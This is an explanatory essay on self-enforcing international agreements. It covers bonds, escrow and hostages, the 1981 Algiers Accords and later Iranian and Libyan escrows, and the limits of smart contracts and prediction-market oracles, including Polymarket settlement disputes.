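# Automated enforcement of agreements: escrow, hardware locks and programmed sanctions

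## What does it take for an agreement to enforce itself?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, even with no court or police force behind the deal. Most private contracts rely on courts. A builder who takes the money and leaves can expect a lawsuit and then a bailiff. Governments that sign a treaty have no bailiff to enforce it, so they have looked for arrangements that by themselves make a breach damaging to whoever commits it, such as a deposit in a neutral bank or a penalty that starts on a fixed date unless someone stops it. Recent proposals for agreements on advanced artificial intelligence extend the idea to computer chips that would not run a forbidden computation. These arrangements all aim to take the decision to punish away from people who might be unwilling to punish when a breach occurs.

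### The commitment problem

Suppose two rival states, North and East, both want to stop building some weapon. Each can keep to an agreed limit or build in secret. The table shows each state's combined gain in security and savings, in arbitrary units, with North's figure first.

| | East keeps the limit | East builds |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| North builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

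If East keeps the limit, North gets 5 by building and 3 by keeping it too. If East builds, North gets 1 by building and 0 by keeping the limit. North therefore does better to build whatever East does. East reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 1, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept the limit. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. It illustrates the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but each expects the other to break it once the other benefits from doing so. North may sincerely intend to keep its promise, but East will still consider what North will want later.

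The problem is important in the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states fight at all, since war is costly and risky and they ought to find a settlement they all prefer. He concluded that essentially two things could stop them. States have private information about their strength and resolve, along with reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit credibly to a bargain that both prefer. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies both points, especially the second, to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI, and argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Powell (2006) cautions that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if it means only that states live in anarchy, and that it explains something only where one can name the particular mechanism. In the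 table, the mechanism is the 2 extra units that a state gains by building while its rival holds back.

A court could solve this problem. If a judge could fine any builder 3 units, North would get 2 from building and 3 from keeping the limit, and so would East. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. He explained that being open to a lawsuit gives a party the power to make a promise, without which it could not borrow or sign a contract. States mostly lack this power. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no force of its own to carry out its judgments. A government that expects to profit from cheating on an arms treaty can refuse the court's jurisdiction beforehand or ignore its judgment afterwards.

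A court supplies both the authority to punish and the ability to tell whether punishment is warranted. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that enforcement depends on both, and he thought disarmament agreements were short of them. A breach may go unnoticed, in which case even a guaranteed punishment would deter nobody. The only punishment anyone can guarantee is the one the injured party can inflict alone, by denouncing the agreement.

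### Repeated dealing, hostages and a single authority

Walking away, the one remaining punishment, is effective when the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. In Telser's (1980) *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a party stops cooperating if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Telser (1987), in a chapter under the same title, stressed that the parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred, and that the victim's only recourse is to end the relationship.

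Suppose North and East face the choice in the table once a year, and each gives up the limit for good once it discovers a breach. If North cheats, it gets 5 that year instead of 3, a gain of 2, but only 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss of 2 each time. Leaving aside any discount for later years, North gains by cheating only if it expects less than one further year of dealing. If the chance of continuing from one year to the next is w, the expected number of further years is w/(1 − w). When w is 0.9, that is nine years, so North would risk 18 units to gain 2, and it keeps the limit. When w is 0.25, it is a third of a year, so the expected loss is only two-thirds of a unit and North breaks the limit.

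Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, pointed out that this theory only works if the end date is unknown. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it. Since both will cheat in the last round whatever happens, good behaviour in the round before earns nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A breach that leaves the cheater dominant has the same effect as a known last round, because the cheater no longer needs anyone's goodwill.

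Schelling had a partial remedy, which was to divide the exchange into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own money. If they take turns making many small payments instead, neither ever risks more than one instalment. The final instalment is still a known last round, but less is at stake in it. The remedy does not work for actions that cannot be divided, such as a surprise attack.

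When future dealings are too short or uncertain to secure an agreement, a party can hand something over in advance. Schelling recommended studying how people made agreements work without trust or legal recourse. They exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show that nobody had poisoned it, and met in public places where a massacre would be difficult. Williamson modeled the use of hostages in ordinary business. In his model, a buyer orders goods that a supplier can make cheaply only with equipment that is useless for anything else. If the buyer cancels, the supplier loses k. The buyer therefore posts a pledge, worth h to the buyer, which the supplier collects on cancellation. When h equals k and the supplier values the pledge as highly as the buyer does, the buyer cancels only if the goods are worth less than the remaining cost of making them, as a single firm owning both businesses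 would. The pledge also benefits the buyer, because the supplier can offer a lower price when the risk of cancellation is covered.

Money is an imperfect pledge because, as Williamson explained, a holder who would enjoy keeping the deposit has a motive to contrive a breach, or to find one in a technicality. He therefore remarked that a king who loves two daughters equally, and must give one as a hostage only to show that he is a good risk, should send the ugly one. Losing her would hurt him just as much, and the holder would be less tempted to keep her. Schelling worried about the other side of the exchange, since the enemy cannot be sure that the king likes his daughter at all. A pledge that would compensate the victim of a breach is also one that the victim would like to keep, which is the best reason for leaving it with somebody else.

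An online summary of Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983), the article behind the model, objects more bluntly that the hostage's fate depends on what the holder would want to do when the moment came. A holder gains by taking cash, but gains nothing by killing a hostage once the deal has already failed. Schelling had found the same weakness in threats generally, and advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement in carrying them out. His example came from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. In 1950 its administrators announced larger allotments for countries that followed especially sound policies and smaller ones for those that did not. This scheme lacked plausibility because the base figures would also depend on judgement, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country's aid had been cut.

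The most drastic answer is to put one authority over everybody. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may never solve. The major risk, according to Bostrom, is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Proposals for self-enforcing agreements are attempts to get some of the enforcement without the singleton.

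### Escrow, hardware locks and programmed sanctions

Proposals for self-enforcing agreements use three kinds of device. In an escrow, a third party holds assets and releases or forfeits them when stated conditions are met. A bond is a deposit held in escrow that its owner recovers by keeping the agreement and loses by breaking it. A hardware lock is a mechanism inside a machine that limits or disables it when its user breaks a rule or a permission lapses. A programmed sanction is a penalty that the parties fix in advance and that takes effect when triggered unless someone stops it.

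Escrow takes the valuable asset out of a party's hands before any breach occurs, while a hardware lock leaves it with the party but stops it working if the party cheats. A programmed sanction moves nothing beforehand. It applies by default, so states that want to punish the offender don't have to act, and any that want to spare it have to gather the votes.

Every self-enforcing agreement needs five parts. It needs a rule that separates keeping the agreement from breaking it, a detector that registers which has happened, a trigger that connects that finding to the consequence, and the consequence itself, which is the loss imposed for breaking the agreement. It also needs a key-holder, whoever can release the assets, sign new rules or disable the device.

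| | Escrow | Hardware lock | Programmed sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | People write and interpret it | People write it; the device applies it | People write and interpret it |
| Detector | Usually people: inspectors, or an official who certifies a document | Automated: a sensor, counter or clock | Usually people; sometimes only a date |
| Trigger | The third party acts on the evidence | Automated | Automated |
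| Consequence | The third party hands over the assets | Automated: the device slows or stops | Automatic in law; officials carry it out |
| Key-holder | People | People | People |

Ordinary escrow involves no mechanical automation. It works because the loser's consent is no longer necessary. Its trigger and consequence become automatic if the third party is replaced by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. The hardware lock automates the most but monitors only a narrow range of activity, since a counter inside one machine can record what that machine does but not what a second machine in another building does. The bottom row shows that in every case somebody can open the lock, and a party deciding whether to sign will want to know who that is.

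### How large the bond must be

How much must a party stand to lose? Let V be the value to it of keeping the agreement, G the extra gain from cheating, B the bond, and p the probability that the detector catches a breach and the bond is lost. A party that keeps the agreement ends with V and gets its deposit back. A party that cheats ends, on average, with V + G − pB. Honesty is the better choice when

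V > V + G − pB, or more simply **pB > G**.

If detection is certain, the bond only has to exceed the gain from breaking the agreement. Schelling analysed a game in which a player incurs a finite penalty for making a move he had promised to avoid. The move would gain him 2 units, so the promise bound him only if the penalty was greater than 2. In the game between North and East, the bond must also exceed 2 units.

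Suppose a state would gain $40 million by breaking an agreement, has placed $60 million in escrow, and knows that inspectors would catch a breach four times in five. Its expected loss is 0.8 × $60 million, or $48 million, which exceeds the gain, so the bond deters a breach. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the expected loss falls to $30 million and the state can expect to profit from cheating. The bond must exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection (G/p), which is now $80 million. It would have to exceed $400 million at a detection rate of one in ten, and $4 billion at one in a hundred. If breaches are undetectable, no bond is large enough, as Schelling pointed out.

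The condition treats p as a single number, but p depends both on inspectors finding a breach and on someone then carrying out the forfeit. If the key-holder fails to carry it out half the time, the expected loss from the original $60 million bond is only $24 million, even with good inspectors. An automatic trigger removes the risk that the key-holder won't act, but it doesn't improve poor inspection.

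The condition also assumes that a cheater who is caught keeps the gain. If detection comes early enough to prevent the gain, the bond need only exceed G(1 − p)/p. At even odds of detection, that is $40 million instead of the $80 million under the original condition. Hardware locks are attractive for this reason, because a machine that blocks the forbidden task leaves little gain for the bond to offset.

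Detectors also raise false alarms. If an honest party loses its bond with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)B > G. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the $60 million bond still narrowly deters a breach ($42 million against $40 million). With q at 0.2 it fails ($36 million against $40 million), because a party that may lose its deposit anyway has less reason to comply. A holder who contrives breaches, as Williamson feared, effectively raises q. Even when q is 0.1, an honest state expects to lose $6 million, so it will sign only if the agreement is worth more to it than that. G may also be too large for the bond to deter a breach, as it could be in a race to build advanced AI.

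### Two British peers in Paris

The War of the Austrian Succession ended in October 1748 with a general return of conquests. France promised to leave the Low Countries within six weeks of ratification. Britain had to return Cape Breton, the North American island with the fortress of Louisbourg, but nobody could complete and confirm a handover across the Atlantic that quickly, so France would have had to perform first and then wait. Under Article IX of the *Treaty of Aix la Chapelle*, George II therefore agreed to send Louis XV two "persons of rank and consideration" as hostages until a certain and authentic account arrived that Britain had returned Cape Breton and its other conquests in the East and West Indies.

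France sent no hostages in return, and the British public was furious. Eagles (2018), in *‘Persons of Rank and Distinction’*, quotes a newspaper correspondent who proposed sending the negotiators themselves. Some people feared that the arrangement would infringe the privileges of Parliament, so the government chose two peers who did not yet sit there: the Earl of Sussex, who was under age, and Lord Cathcart, a Scottish peer whom his fellow peers had not yet elected to represent them. Cathcart volunteered, according to a letter of November 1748 in The National Archives. The two men dined with the king and asked London for more supplies for entertaining. At the end of August 1749 France declared itself satisfied that the British had left Cape Breton, but the hostages liked Paris and stayed until October.

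The arrangement had all five parts, and people carried out each one. The rule was that the British would return the island, including the artillery they had found there when it surrendered. The detector was a report from across the ocean, and its arrival was the trigger for releasing two noblemen held in France. The consequence of non-performance was that they would remain there for an unknown length of time, because the negotiators had accepted that they could not fix a date for the handover. The key-holder was the French king, who was also the creditor.

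The pledge looks weak when measured against pB > G. Detection was close to certain, because Britain could hardly keep a fortress in secret. But Louisbourg was one of Britain's few major successes in the war, and the comfortable detention of two young peers is unlikely to have outweighed it. Britain more likely returned the fortress because it wanted the rest of the bargain, including the French withdrawal from the Low Countries and the return of Madras, and because keeping it would have risked restarting a war that both sides wanted to pause. The hostages gave France security during the months when it had already given up its conquests and Britain had not, but they gave none for the peace that followed. The two countries were at war again in the following decade.

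## How has escrow worked between hostile states?

In 1748 the French king held Britain's pledge himself, but hostile governments have since left such pledges with a neutral third party. The best-documented case is the deal that ended the Tehran hostage crisis in January 1981.

On 4 November 1979 demonstrators overran the US embassy in Tehran and took the Americans inside hostage. Ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets in American hands, including dollar deposits at the foreign branches of American banks. Banks and companies with claims against Iran filed about 400 lawsuits, many of them seeking the frozen money. The United States also went to the International Court of Justice, according to the US Justice Department's history of the crisis. The court ruled in May 1980 that Iran had to release the hostages, but Iran ignored the ruling. The United States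 never asked the UN Security Council to enforce it, apparently because the Soviet Union had vetoed sanctions a few months earlier. By the autumn Iran still held 52 hostages and the United States held billions of dollars of Iranian money, and neither could safely release what it held before the other did.

### Fifty-two people and $7.955 billion

The settlement, known as the Algiers Accords, took the form of a declaration by Algeria, the go-between, to which both governments gave their formal adherence. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and the papers attached to it laid out the exchange in this order:

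1. The United States would move Iranian gold, securities and cash to the Bank of England, into accounts in the name of the Algerian central bank.
2. Once the Algerian central bank reported that assets worth $7.955 billion had arrived, including 1.63 million ounces of gold, Iran would immediately let the 52 Americans go.
3. The Algerian government would certify to its central bank that all 52, whose names were on a list supplied by the United States, had safely left Iran.
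4. The Algerian central bank would instruct the Bank of England to pay out.

Until Algeria issued the certificate, either side could pull out on 72 hours' notice. The Bank of England would return everything to the United States if Iran pulled out, or if the United States gave notice and the 72 hours ran out without a certificate. But if Algeria certified the hostages' departure during an American notice period, the payout would go ahead anyway. Without that rule, Washington could have cancelled the deal as soon as the aircraft took off. Any amendment to the escrow agreement needed the written consent of all four signatories: the US government, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the central banks of Iran and Algeria.

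Neither side could therefore end up with both the people and the money. Unlike the bond described earlier, the arrangement would not have left a party that cheated worse off than before it signed. If Iran had kept the hostages, its assets would have been frozen again, and it would have lost only what the bargain offered. That was enough to deter cheating because the bargain offered a great deal and a breach would have been obvious. Algeria had to establish whether 52 named people had left Iran, which it could do without judging anyone's good faith.

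On 20 January 1981, Carter's last day in office, the whole exchange went through. The Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay off syndicated loans that Iran had taken out or guaranteed, each from a group of banks with at least one American member. The Bank of England kept $1.418 billion for Iran's other debts to American banks and for disputed sums. The rest, about $2.87 billion, or a little over a third of the total, went in cash to Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank.

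This division suited both sides. Iran had demanded the return of all its overseas deposits, which would have left the American banks with no security for their loans. *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Holtzmann, Aldrich, and Brower* (1986) quotes the American negotiator Warren Christopher, who explained that the banks gave up the deposits only "momentarily" before the escrow agent returned most of the money to them. Carter also had to protect the people who made the transfers, because creditors were claiming some of the same assets in court. In the White House's *Direction Relating to Establishment of Escrow Accounts* (1981), he authorised the Treasury to compel the Federal Reserve to take part, and barred courts from holding anyone liable for complying in good faith.

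The escrow did not cover every promise in the accords. The United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, but nobody held a deposit that Iran could claim if the United States broke that pledge. Iran later accused it of intervening and of aiding Iraq in its war against Iran.

### The surplus that nobody had assigned

The $3.667 billion in New York, which the parties called Dollar Account No. 1, was more than needed. Over $4 million remained after the Federal Reserve repaid the loans on its list. Banks then returned more money after discovering that Iran had already paid some of the non-American lenders directly. With interest, the balance reached $399 million at the end of 1983 and $485.4 million by 31 March 1986, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986). The accords had created this tribunal in The Hague to decide claims between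 the two countries and their citizens. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three.

Under the accords, Iran would eventually get back whatever was left in the other accounts, but there was no such rule for Dollar Account No. 1. This made the accords an incomplete contract, one that does not say what to do in every situation that may arise. The omission was accidental. Holtzmann and colleagues explain that the negotiators had meant the $3.667 billion and the $1.418 billion to back each other up. If the larger fund ran short, the Bank of England would top it up from the smaller one. Any surplus in the larger fund would go to the smaller one and finally to Iran.

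The final text included the rule for a shortage, but the rule for a surplus was in a model telex attached to a set of technical clarifications. Iran rejected the clarifications at the last minute for other reasons. Bank Markazi nonetheless sent a telex with the surplus rule in it on 20 January 1981, and the US Treasury gave the Federal Reserve matching instructions the same day. Ten days later the Treasury told the Federal Reserve to keep any surplus instead. Bank Markazi withdrew its own telex in November.

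Iran asked the tribunal to order the money's immediate return, in what became part of Case A15. The United States acknowledged that Iran had an interest in the money, but argued that only a new agreement could release it, and only after creditors' claims were settled. The tribunal refused to treat the accords' silence as a "legal vacuum". It relied on a general principle at the start of the accords, the United States' promise to restore Iran's financial position as far as possible to what it was before the freeze. Keeping money that no longer had a purpose was incompatible with that promise. The tribunal therefore told the two governments to negotiate how much the remaining creditors might need and to send the rest to Iran.

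The three American judges dissented, because they thought the general principle concerned only the lifting of the freeze and that both governments had assumed in January 1981 that any surplus would stay where it was until all the bank claims were settled. Their account of what the negotiators expected is persuasive, but their reading would have left the money under one party's control until the claims were settled, however long that took. The $3.667 billion was no longer in escrow once it reached New York, where the Federal Reserve held it as the US government's agent and under its own "sole direction".

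The tribunal had allowed four months for the talks. They failed, and Iran asked it to step in again in January 1987, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award* (1987). That May, more than six years after the omission in the last hours of bargaining, the tribunal corrected it by ordering the United States to transfer most of the balance. The account had grown to $520 million. *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the United States would send about $454 million and keep $66 million for outstanding claims. Iran's official news agency announced that the money had arrived about a week after the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

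### An account that Iran had to refill

The accords also created a Security Account to pay the tribunal's awards against Iran. Algeria's central bank again acted as escrow agent, this time with a Dutch bank as depositary. An exchange of notes between the American and Dutch governments (*Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering*, Tractatenblad, 1981) made the funds immune from attachment in both countries and barred the depositary from investing them in the United States or Iran.

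The Security Account was easy to fill. The depositary was to pass Iran half of each Iranian deposit that arrived from banks inside the United States, and keep the other half until it had $1 billion. In August 1981 the United States transferred $2.038 billion, and the Dutch bank put $1 billion into the account and sent Iran the rest. Iran was to top up the account promptly whenever awards reduced the balance below $500 million. That duty would end only when the tribunal's president certified that every award against Iran had been satisfied, and Iran would then receive whatever was left.

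Iran topped up the Security Account for years. On 5 November 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million, and the bank notified Iran by telex the same day. This time Iran did not restore the $500 million minimum. The United States brought Case A28 in September 1993. An award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded a settlement in which Iran let the balance of the old $1.418 billion fund go into the Security Account, but the total stayed below the minimum. The Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) came more than seven years after the United States brought the case.

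Iran argued mainly that the account already held enough. Only two private American claims remained, which Iran valued at no more than $62 million combined, before interest, and it objected to keeping $500 million in the account to cover them. It also cited lower oil prices, the long war with Iraq and what it regarded as American wrongdoing, and argued that its payments so far came as close to full performance as circumstances required. The United States replied that the minimum was a fixed sum so that nobody would have to guess the value of undecided claims. It added that the pending claims, including an American counterclaim, exceeded $500 million.

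The tribunal accepted the United States' reading of the text. It held that the account existed to guarantee payment as well as to make it, and that nobody could know the largest possible award without first deciding the remaining cases. The two governments could have written a guarantee that shrank as the number of claims fell, if they had wanted one. The war with Iraq had already begun when Iran accepted the obligation.

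The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal was much more cautious about the remedy. The United States had asked the tribunal to order Iran to pay, and to let it pay any sums it owed Iran under the tribunal's awards into the Security Account until the balance reached $500 million. The second request would have made the top-up nearly automatic, as long as Iran kept winning awards. The tribunal denied both requests because it expected Iran to comply voluntarily. According to a concurring opinion, the United States had suffered no quantifiable loss, so damages were not a useful remedy either.

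Iran still did not pay. In Case A33, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found in *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) that its expectation of payment "did not materialize" and formally requested Iran to replenish the account. The Tribunal added that it had no power to enforce its decisions, and it refused an American request to suspend Iran's own pending claims until Iran complied.

In the condition pB > G, detection was certain because the bank could read the balance, but B was zero because nothing further happened to Iran if it failed to pay. Iran's gain from not paying was modest, since it would still have owned the money after depositing it, but it kept the use of about $246 million and avoided exposing that sum to future awards. The money already in the account was well secured, but Iran had no incentive under the escrow to add more. Still, the account did what most claimants needed.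 Iran told the tribunal that it had paid every award to American nationals by the time of the 2003 hearing, and it pledged to add money if a further award required it. The lack of an incentive to top up the account would have mattered far more if large awards had kept coming.

The United States handed over $454 million in 1987, but Iran later would not add $246 million, and the tribunal could not compel either of them to pay. One likely reason for the difference is that in 1987 American companies still had many claims before the tribunal and needed Iran to keep refilling the account that paid them. By 2004 those private claims were gone, and the tribunal had declined to put Iran's own claims at risk. The prospect of future dealings, as in Telser's theory, explains both decisions better than the design of the accounts does.

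### Lockerbie and Qatar

In 2003, Libya used escrow to exchange compensation for an end to sanctions. A bomb had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people. Libya agreed with lawyers for the victims' families to place $2.7 billion, or up to $10 million per victim, in an account at the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based bank that serves central banks. The families would receive $4 million per victim when the United Nations lifted its sanctions on Libya, another $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and the final $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya could take back any money still in the account after a deadline.

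These triggers needed no inspector, because a Security Council vote and a presidential order are public acts. The deal also divided the exchange into steps, as Schelling advised. The United Nations lifted its sanctions in September 2003 and the United States lifted most of its own a year later, and the bank released $8 million per victim. But Libya was still on the terrorism list when the deadline for the last step passed, and it took back about $540 million. The United States removed Libya from the list in 2006, but by then the escrow was empty. The families received the last $2 million per victim only in 2008, after the two governments had negotiated a wider settlement and Libya had paid $1.5 billion into a new fund.

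A more recent exchange between Iran and the United States went worse for the side that carried out its part first. American sanctions had kept South Korean banks from paying out about $6 billion that Iran had earned from oil. In September 2023 the money moved to restricted accounts in Qatar, Iran let five Americans leave, and the United States granted clemency to five Iranians. Iran could use the money only for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, under American oversight.

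On 7 October Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. Within days American officials told members of Congress that they and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran draw on the funds. Iran had not yet spent any of the money. It protested that the United States could not go back on the deal, but it had already released its prisoners and had nothing left to withhold.

### Custody, certification and time

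| | Who held the money | What triggered payment | Length of the exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage release, 1981 | Bank of England, for Algeria's central bank | Algeria's certificate | One day | Both sides performed |
| Dollar Account No. 1 | Federal Reserve Bank of New York | Loans due; no rule for a surplus | Over six years | United States returned $454 million on the tribunal's order |
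| Security Account | Dutch bank, for Algeria's central bank | Tribunal awards | Over two decades | Iran paid private awards but stopped restoring the minimum |
| Lockerbie | Bank for International Settlements | Public acts of the UN and United States | Planned in months; took five years | Escrow paid four-fifths; a new deal covered the rest |
| Qatar funds | Banks in Qatar | Humanitarian purchases under American oversight | Open-ended | Iran released prisoners; United States and Qatar withheld the money |

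A neutral intermediary evidently does not guarantee payment if one side can still object after the other has done its part. Algeria was the intermediary in 1981 and Qatar in 2023. In 1981 the right to cancel expired as soon as Algeria certified that the hostages had left, so no later quarrel could stop the payout. In 2023 the United States could still object to payments after Iran had done its part, with no end date, so an event outside the prisoner exchange could keep Iran from getting the money. Replacing the banks with a smart contract might remove some of that discretion, but someone would still have to tell the program that the prisoners had left.

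The length of the exchange mattered at least as much. Escrow worked best when both sides performed once, within hours, and the fact to be certified was simple. Over years, awards drained the Security Account and a deadline emptied the Lockerbie account, while the governments' reasons for cooperating changed. A limit on weapons or computing would also have to last for years, so it resembles the Security Account more than the hostage exchange. Its designers could require the whole deposit at the start, which is expensive, or have the holder take each top-up from money already passing through it. The Dutch bank filled the Security Account the second way in 1981, and Iran had to consent to each deposit only after that money ran out.

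## Can a smart contract replace the trusted third party?

In the 1981 hostage exchange, the Bank of England held Iran's money and the Algerian government certified that the hostages had left. A smart contract could replace the bank. Researchers Bernhard Reinsberg and Niklas Lehmann disagree about whether it could also replace the Algerian government, and Lehmann doubts that states would gain much even from replacing the bank.

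### From a vending machine to a treaty

The computer scientist Nick Szabo developed the idea of a smart contract in the mid-1990s and regarded the vending machine as its primitive ancestor. A buyer inserts money and the machine releases a candy bar. Szabo argued, according to Garfinkel's summary in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (2021), that people would not need to trust each other or an intermediary if their contract were carried out automatically by a mechanism they could inspect but not tamper with.

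The owner of a vending machine can still open it and take the money, but no single operator can change a blockchain, which is a ledger of accounts and transactions that many computers keep jointly. Ethereum, a blockchain that went live in 2015, also stores programs that can hold its currency, ether. Garfinkel gives the example of two people playing chess for money. Each pays a deposit to the program and submits moves to it. They need no referee because every move is on the ledger, and the program sends the loser's deposit to the winner.

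A non-aggression treaty between North and East, the two imaginary states from the start, might look like this in simplified code:

```
PARTIES   North, East
ARBITER   an account whose reports both states accept
STAKE     $60 million from each state
EXPIRY    ten years after both stakes arrive

IF only one stake has arrived after 30 days:
    return it; end

IF Arbiter reports "North attacked East" before EXPIRY:
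    pay both stakes to East; end

IF Arbiter reports "East attacked North" before EXPIRY:
    pay both stakes to North; end

IF EXPIRY passes with no report:
    return each stake to its owner; end
```

The smart contract would hold the stakes and apply the rules without a bank. The 30-day rule protects a state that pays in first. If one state attacks, the victim gets both stakes. Once both stakes have arrived, neither state can withdraw, so a new government in North cannot recall the money its predecessor deposited.

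The arbiter is what programmers call an oracle, a person, device or vote that reports outside events to a smart contract. The program can check that a report came from the arbiter's account, but it cannot check whether an attack happened. This limitation, known as the oracle problem, does not arise in the chess game.

### Reinsberg's case for binding states

Reinsberg (2020), in *Fully-automated liberalism?*, argues that smart contracts could let states make credible promises to each other without a world government. A state would deposit funds that it would lose if it broke its word. Other states could rely on the promise because the penalty would be certain. He compares such deposits to royal intermarriage, which resembles the hostage-giving that Schelling and Williamson discussed.

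Reinsberg's main example is the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which states set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. He proposes that each state pay a deposit into a smart contract, which would distribute the money to people who have planted trees if the state missed its target. The contract could stay dormant until enough states had joined, so that early joiners take no undue risk. Deposits would also bind later governments. Reinsberg suggests that if President Obama had staked money on the agreement, the deposit would have gone to climate projects when President Trump withdrew, and this could have fully offset the effect of the withdrawal. That would have required a very large deposit, which Obama would have had to fund.

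Reinsberg proposes two ways to supply the facts. Connected devices could report some of them directly. For example, satellite images can show whether a country has preserved a forest. For other facts he suggests prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if a stated event happens. If a claim that pays $1 if an invasion has happened trades at 98 cents, traders are almost sure it has. They have a reason to be right because they have staked their own money. Reinsberg likes both methods because they avoid giving more power to international organisations, which may use it for their own ends.

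He also concedes that a contract can be fully automated only if the relevant events happen on the blockchain itself. Someone could fool a solar sensor, for example, by shining an ultraviolet lamp on it. He concedes too that powerful states would probably stay out, or promise only what they already meant to do, for fear of a penalty that nobody could waive. The certainty of the penalty strengthens the deterrent for a state that has signed, but it also gives a state that expects to cheat more reason not to sign.

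### Who reports the attack?

Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, applies the idea to two nations on the brink of war that want a treaty much like the one above. His first objection is that somebody must still decide whether a breach has occurred. If one nation reports an attack and the other denies it, the contract needs a third party that both trust, and the penalty depends on that party's judgement.

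Lehmann argues that prediction markets still need a judge, because someone must settle the bets. A claim that pays $1 if North invaded East cannot pay out until somebody rules on whether North did. A market could do without a judge by treating its own final price as the truth, but traders would then be betting on each other's bets, with no outside fact to correct the price. A state with a large bond at risk could try to move the price in its favor by trading. With connected devices, a fault could trigger a payment, and whoever operates the device or breaks into it becomes the third party.

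Customers of the betting site Polymarket bet cryptocurrency on yes-or-no questions, many of them about wars and diplomacy. To settle a question, somebody proposes an answer and backs it with a bond, according to an audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period. Disputes can end in a vote by owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and those with more tokens have more votes.

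In January 2026 Polymarket faced almost the same question that Lehmann's treaty raises. American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid killed 75 people, according to Quartz, and President Trump announced that the United States would "run" the country. Customers had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. According to Oninvest, the terms required a military operation aimed at gaining control of Venezuelan territory, and left the outcome to a consensus of reliable sources. Polymarket said that a mission to seize one man did not qualify. It declined to pay those who had bet on an invasion, and some of them accused it of changing the question after the event.

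Polymarket's reading of its own terms was defensible. But if a non-aggression treaty had used the same words, a state could have sent troops into its neighbour, killed dozens of people, abducted the president and still recovered its bond. The ruling also relied on a company's statement of what a word meant, which neither a sensor nor a market price could have supplied.

Votes by token holders have a different weakness, which is that someone can buy a majority. In March 2025 Polymarket settled a $7 million market as though the United States and Ukraine had agreed a deal on Ukrainian minerals, although nobody had confirmed one. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeated a report that one holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes. That implies roughly 20 million votes in all, so a majority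 would take just over 10 million tokens. The token, UMA, has traded at around 50 cents, which would put the cost of a majority at about $5 million. Buying so many tokens would push the price up, and a scandal would later push it down, so the buyer would risk a real loss. That risk might deter someone with a share in a $7 million bet, but it would hardly deter a state about to forfeit billions.

Many of the voters are not neutral either. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money staked on the result, according to The Defiant's (2026) summary of the same investigation, and in most disputes the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes. Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts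 reach a vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. That is a fair defence for a betting site with a huge number of routine questions, but a treaty would have one question, and a state accused of aggression would dispute the answer almost every time.

People with money at stake can also pressure those who supply the facts. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent in Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. He learned afterwards that people had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, under rules that excluded intercepted missiles. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (2026), Fabian describes how strangers pressed him to write that the missile had been intercepted. One circulated a forged email in which he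 appeared to agree. Another threatened him, offered him money, and mentioned details about his neighbourhood and family. He refused and went to the police.

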